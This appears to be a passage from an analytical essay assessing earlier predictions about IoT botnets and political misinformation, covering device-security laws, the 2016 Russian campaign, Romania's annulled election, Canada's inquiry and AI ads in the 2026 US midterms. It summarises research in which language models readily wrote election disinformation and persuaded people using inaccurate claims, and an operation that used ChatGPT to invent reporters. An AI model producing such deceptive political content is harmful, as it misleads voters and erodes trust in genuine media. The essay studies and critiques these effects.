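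There were fewer connected devices than expected, but this did not make attacks smaller. The largest attacks of 2025 used only a few million devices, roughly one in every several thousand.

### What the new laws require

Britain and the European Union now regulate the devices themselves. Canada's 2025 strategy mostly promises to consider doing so.

| | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
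| UK product security law, in force since April 2024 | No shared or easily guessed default passwords; a contact for reporting flaws; a published end date for security updates | Any minimum period for updates |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024 | From 11 September 2026, manufacturers report flaws that attackers are exploiting; from 11 December 2027, secure design and updates, normally for at least five years | Cars, which have their own rules; the design rules do not cover most products already on sale before December 2027 |
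| Canada's 2025 strategy | Nothing yet from device manufacturers | Binding security standards for consumer devices |

The British law targets the weakness Mirai used in 2016. It would do little about old routers like those Volt Typhoon hijacked, because a manufacturer can comply by announcing a short period of support. The EU's five-year rule is much stronger, but people often keep a router longer than that.

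Neither law deals easily with devices that are already infected when they leave the factory. Google's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) describes more than 10 million Android devices with pre-installed malware, which criminals used mainly for advertising fraud. A strong password does not protect a device sold with malware already on it. Importers and shops have duties under both laws, so regulators can pursue them, but labelling rules are unlikely to deter a seller who is willing to ship malware.

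In *Canada's National Cyber Security Strategy* (Public Safety Canada, 2025), the government promises to "explore" security labels for connected devices, along with legislation, regulation and incentives for secure technology. A label helps a careful buyer choose a more secure camera, but people whose websites are flooded with traffic from hacked cameras have no say in which cameras others buy. A more useful idea in the strategy is the telecommunications regulator's plan to make internet providers block botnets, once it has consulted on the rules. A provider can block a botnet's commands regardless of the device's maker or age. Such rules would need limits, though, because they also give providers more power over what their customers can reach.

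### A correct claim, but not a new one

Wilner's claim about connected devices was not new, because the Mirai botnet had already used such devices in attacks in 2016. Even states' use of routers was public by May 2018, when the FBI seized a web address used to control VPNFilter, a network of about 500,000 infected routers and storage devices that US officials linked to Russian hackers.

Later evidence supports the claim much better on growth. The largest known attack when the brief appeared, in March 2018, reached 1.7 terabits per second and came from misconfigured servers, not hijacked devices. The 2025 record was about 18 times larger, while the number of IoT devices had roughly tripled since 2018. By then, attackers had also gained the ability to reach devices behind home routers on a large scale.

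The evidence on cause is also good, and simpler than for AI, because investigators can identify many of the devices sending the traffic. Faster connections and reflection attacks also contributed to the growth. But Wilner claimed only that connected devices provide new means of attack, which the evidence clearly supports.

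## Digital misinformation and its political effects

The effect of a false story on an election is much harder to see than the effect of a botnet attack on a website, which either stays up or goes down. Millions of people may read the story, but nobody can rerun the election without it and compare the results.

It helps to divide an influence campaign into five steps. The organisers have to:

1. make the content;
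2. run false accounts, so that the content seems to come from ordinary people;
3. reach an audience;
4. change what some of that audience think;
5. change an outcome, such as who wins an election.

A misinformation campaign can succeed at one step and fail at the next. Most of the evidence consists of counts of posts and views, which measure only the steps up to reaching an audience.

### The Russian operation of 2016

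The Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, ran the best-known campaign of this kind before the 2016 US election. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025), its team of 400 published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at their peak, including blogs, memes, comments and tweets. This count must leave out most of the tweets, since the 3 million in the public archive would have taken nearly 60 years to post at that rate. The team posted through 470 pages, accounts and groups, and reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook.

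The Facebook figure is the number of users who could have seen some of the material over two years, which is very different from the number who read or believed it. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) came closer to measuring an effect by surveying 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the campaign and linking each person's answers to the posts in their feed.

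One percent of the users accounted for 70 percent of exposures to Russian accounts. In the last month, an average feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans saw about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did, so the campaign mainly reached people who already favoured Donald Trump.

Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between seeing these posts and changing one's views or vote. They estimated a fall of 0.18 percentage points in Trump's vote, with a range from a fall of 1.15 to a rise of 0.78. The top of that range is not trivial, since Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points. But only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so any effect on the whole electorate would have been much smaller.

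The study does not cover Facebook, or the Democratic emails that Russian hackers stole and leaked, which may well have mattered more. It also cannot prove cause and effect, because nobody randomly assigned people to see Russian posts.

### What AI changes before anyone reads the post

Williams and colleagues tested whether language models could do the agency's writing. They gave 13 models 2,200 prompts asking for false news articles, profiles for fake accounts, posts reacting to the news and replies agreeing with the posts, all for an invented campaign in Britain. Some articles gave a false voting date for a particular town, and others accused a named member of Parliament of misusing campaign funds. Only three models refused more than 10 percent of the prompts in any category.

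Then 2,340 people in the UK tried to tell the models' writing from human writing. For 9 of the 13 models, they judged the AI's text to be human more than half the time. They judged text from Meta's Llama 3 to be human most often, 62 percent of the time, which was more often than they did for text written by people.

Williams and colleagues estimate that ten articles a day from a Chinese content service would cost about $4,500 a month, while Google's Gemini could write them for 30 cents. But $4,500 is little to a state that can employ 400 people, so the saving probably matters more to small groups. States may gain more from text that sounds local, since foreign operations have often struggled to pass as local.

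The experiment shows that writing the text is no longer much of an obstacle for a misinformation campaign. It doesn't show whether people would have believed or shared the stories, because participants knew they were fictional and judged only who had written them. The models date from 2019 to 2024, so the results probably understate what a campaign could produce in 2026.

AI also helps people create false identities. According to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that it had stopped an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 false stories. The operatives aimed the stories at small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, and some legitimate outlets published them.

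AI helps much less with finding an audience. A thousand new accounts with no followers reach almost nobody, however well written their posts are. Most people who saw Russian tweets in 2016 saw them because an ordinary user they followed had shared them. The Iranian operatives used an old method to get around this problem, relying on the existing readership of real news outlets.

Chatbots can also misinform voters without a disinformation campaign. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, report that 8 percent of US adults used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. In an audit, accuracy was about 92 to 95 percent for most answers about when, where and how to vote, but it was lower in Spanish, and some of the errors could cause a person to lose their vote.

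### How well AI persuades

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people to compare AI models with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and champion debaters. In the experiments on political opinion, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text for about 14 minutes.

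The AI moved opinions about 13 points further than a chat about a neutral subject did. The debaters moved them 8.3 points further, even with paid preparation and cash prizes. The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it could write. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

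When the researchers contacted 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

This is strong evidence that AI can change the minds of people who agree to talk to it. It provides little evidence of how many voters would talk to a campaign's chatbot for 15 minutes without being paid. The voter experiments that Nature Asia (2025) describes have a similar limitation, since participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. A campaign that did get voters talking could avoid much of the decay by waiting until the last week before the election.

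In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested tailored arguments as part of an earlier study with 76,977 people in Britain. Tailoring added less than half a point to persuasion on average, which casts doubt on the popular fear of disinformation written for individual voters, a scenario Brundage and colleagues imagined for swing districts in 2018. Including more factual claims increased persuasion much more, but the most persuasive set-ups were also less accurate, with about 30 percent of claims wrong compared with 16 percent on average. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors seem more like a by-product of making many claims than the source of the model's influence.

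The same persuasive ability can correct false beliefs. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had ChatGPT discuss economic misconceptions with people who held them. The conversations reduced the misconceptions, but the effect was 28 percent weaker when participants first read that the model was biased against their party. Politicians could therefore make a false claim harder to correct by accusing the chatbot of bias.

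### Romania's annulled election

In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist with pro-Russian views, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election with about 23 percent of the vote. The Constitutional Court annulled the round in December after intelligence emerged of a months-long influence campaign in his favour, as Lahmann, Custers and Scott (2025) recount in *The fundamental rights risks of countering cognitive warfare with artificial intelligence*.

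The intelligence documents that Romania's president released described thousands of coordinated TikTok accounts and payments to influencers, although Georgescu had declared no campaign spending. They compared the methods to Russia's but contained no proof that the Russian state had run the campaign. The Romanian news site Snoop later reported that the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate, had paid for a TikTok campaign that ended up promoting Georgescu. Deepfakes also appeared during the election, but the published evidence was mainly about the accounts and payments.

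The documents also did not show how many votes the campaign had won. Many Romanians were angry with the established parties and might have chosen Georgescu anyway. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, warned that courts should not annul elections based on classified intelligence alone.

The response to the campaign had a clearer effect than the campaign itself. Election officials barred Georgescu from the May 2025 rerun, and Nicușor Dan, the pro-European mayor of Bucharest, won it. Eady and colleagues call the effects of a country's response to interference "second-order effects."

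### Canada's inquiry and the 2025 election

Canada held a public inquiry into foreign interference in its 2019 and 2021 elections. In her final report of January 2025, Commissioner Marie-Josée Hogue concluded that interference had not changed which party formed the government, though it may have affected the result in a few districts. Kenny Chiu, a Conservative, lost his seat in British Columbia in 2021 after false stories about his proposal for a register of foreign agents spread in Chinese-language media, including the messaging app WeChat. Hogue thought the stories could have affected the result, but could not show that they did.

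She still wrote that information manipulation "poses the single biggest risk to our democracy". A few doubtful districts seem too little to support that claim, unless the main danger lies in the future or in something other than seats, such as public trust.

During Canada's April 2025 election, a federal task force reported that a WeChat account it linked to the Chinese Communist Party was spreading stories about Mark Carney, the Liberal leader. Many deepfakes of Carney also circulated. A lot of them imitated news broadcasts to advertise investment scams, so their makers wanted money rather than votes. Meta had blocked Canadian news on Facebook since 2023 in a dispute over paying publishers, so users who saw a fake CBC report there could not check it against CBC's own Facebook page.

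### The US midterms of 2026

The best studies of the midterms so far measure advertising and chatbot use, not effects on votes. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, found that many of the ads did not disclose their use of AI, because state laws differ. Two weeks later, Chris Walker (2026), in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads*, reported higher total spending and said the vast majority of the ads came from Republican campaigns, which showed Democratic opponents in invented scenes.

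The Republicans did badly, and James Talarico, one of the candidates deepfakes targeted most, won the Senate race in Texas. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, treats the ads as a failure, and Republican strategists told her that campaigns were still learning how to use AI. But election results alone cannot show that the ads had no effect, because a candidate can lose votes to an ad and still win. A fair test would compare voters randomly assigned to see an ad with voters who were not shown it.

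Unlike the Russian operation, these ads came from American campaigns, which often paid for them openly, so the usual defences against foreign interference do not apply.

### How much misinformation changes

Sceptics point out that election fakes have been common for several years without a measured effect of any size. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Images and Deepfakes Had Little Effect on 2024 Elections* (2024) reports that the Alan Turing Institute found only 27 viral pieces of AI content across the British, French and European Union elections that summer. Many deepfakes are not meant to deceive. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* describes a Californian candidate with laryngitis who openly used a cloned voice to read his typed messages to voters.

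Fakes that are meant to deceive may not need AI either. A study described in WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* supports this. The Utah Valley University study covered in KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* is compatible with that finding, because a deepfake can be as convincing as a real video and still be no more deceptive than a false article.

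Sceptics are probably right that misinformation has changed few votes so far. Their evidence is weaker for fakes that appear just before polling, when nobody has time to answer them. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, during a legal ban on campaign news, a fake recording seemed to show the candidate Michal Šimečka discussing how to rig the vote. His party lost, but nobody can say whether the recording was the reason.

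The main reply to the sceptics is that they should be measuring whether fakes erode trust in real recordings. People who learn that any video might be fake may stop believing real ones, and a politician embarrassed by a genuine recording can call it a forgery. Josephine Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reports that experts worry about this, and Bode and Groome found that election officials do too. An expert who spoke to NPR (2024) described a "general polluting of the information ecosystem" in which people "just started to give up".

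There is some evidence that people mistake authentic content for AI output. PetaPixel reports that social media users mistook real photos for AI images more often than the reverse. In an experiment by Williams and colleagues, the more often people mistook a model's text for human writing, the more often they also mistook human writing for AI.

But trust falls slowly and for many reasons, including real scandals. Ingvild Bode (2024), in *AI Technologies and International Relations*, cites research according to which measuring the impact of such disinformation is "nearly always impossible". Sceptics therefore cannot treat the lack of a measurement as evidence of no effect, and those who say the damage is too slow to see should explain what evidence would prove them wrong. Regular surveys in which people judge whether genuine recordings are real would be a good way to start collecting that evidence.

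### Canada's response and free expression

Canada has mostly responded to misinformation by informing the public rather than removing content. Since 2019 a panel of senior civil servants has been able to warn the public during a campaign if an incident threatens a free and fair election. It issued no warning in 2019, 2021 or 2025. The high threshold is sensible, since an official statement that foreign lies are helping one party would itself influence the vote. But it means that a misinformation campaign in a single district, like the one against Chiu, can run without a warning. In 2025 the task force partly made up for this with regular briefings, and disclosed the WeChat activity three weeks before the vote.

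Banning falsehoods has proved harder. In 2018 Parliament rewrote the offence of making certain false statements about a candidate and dropped the word "knowingly". An Ontario court struck down the new version in 2021 because it violated freedom of expression by allowing people to be punished for repeating false statements they honestly believed. Parliament then put "knowingly" back.

Hogue's inquiry recommended that the government consider creating a body to monitor public online material for misinformation that could affect elections. Lahmann and colleagues explain that AI systems used for this purpose have to process data about many people who have done nothing wrong in order to find hostile accounts, and will sometimes flag the wrong accounts. Because the evidence of harm is contested, they argue that governments can justify such measures only as a precaution, with a clear legal basis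 and in strict proportion to the risk. A government also has a conflict of interest when it monitors what citizens write about it during an election.

A narrow ban on knowingly lying about when, where and how to vote seems much easier to defend. Officials can check such statements against public facts, and nobody's political opinion depends on them. The ban would not cover a fake video of a party leader, though.

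### Many attempts, few proven gains

Wilner's claim about misinformation was not new in 2018. A warning about AI-made propaganda would have been newer, but the abstract of "Cybersecurity and its discontents" does not connect AI with misinformation. In his NATO paper, Wilner relays other people's warnings about deepfakes.

The claim that misinformation would grow has better support. Small groups can now produce large amounts of fluent propaganda, and American parties spend tens of millions of dollars on invented scenes. It is less clear that falsehoods make up a larger share of what people read, since AI has also made honest content easier to produce.

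Wilner was right about misinformation "for political and geostrategic gain" if the phrase describes an aim, since investigators have repeatedly caught people pursuing it. There is little evidence that the campaigns achieve that gain, but the abstract does not claim that they do, so this should not count against Wilner. Some readers may have taken the warning to mean that false posts would decide elections, which no one has yet been able to show.
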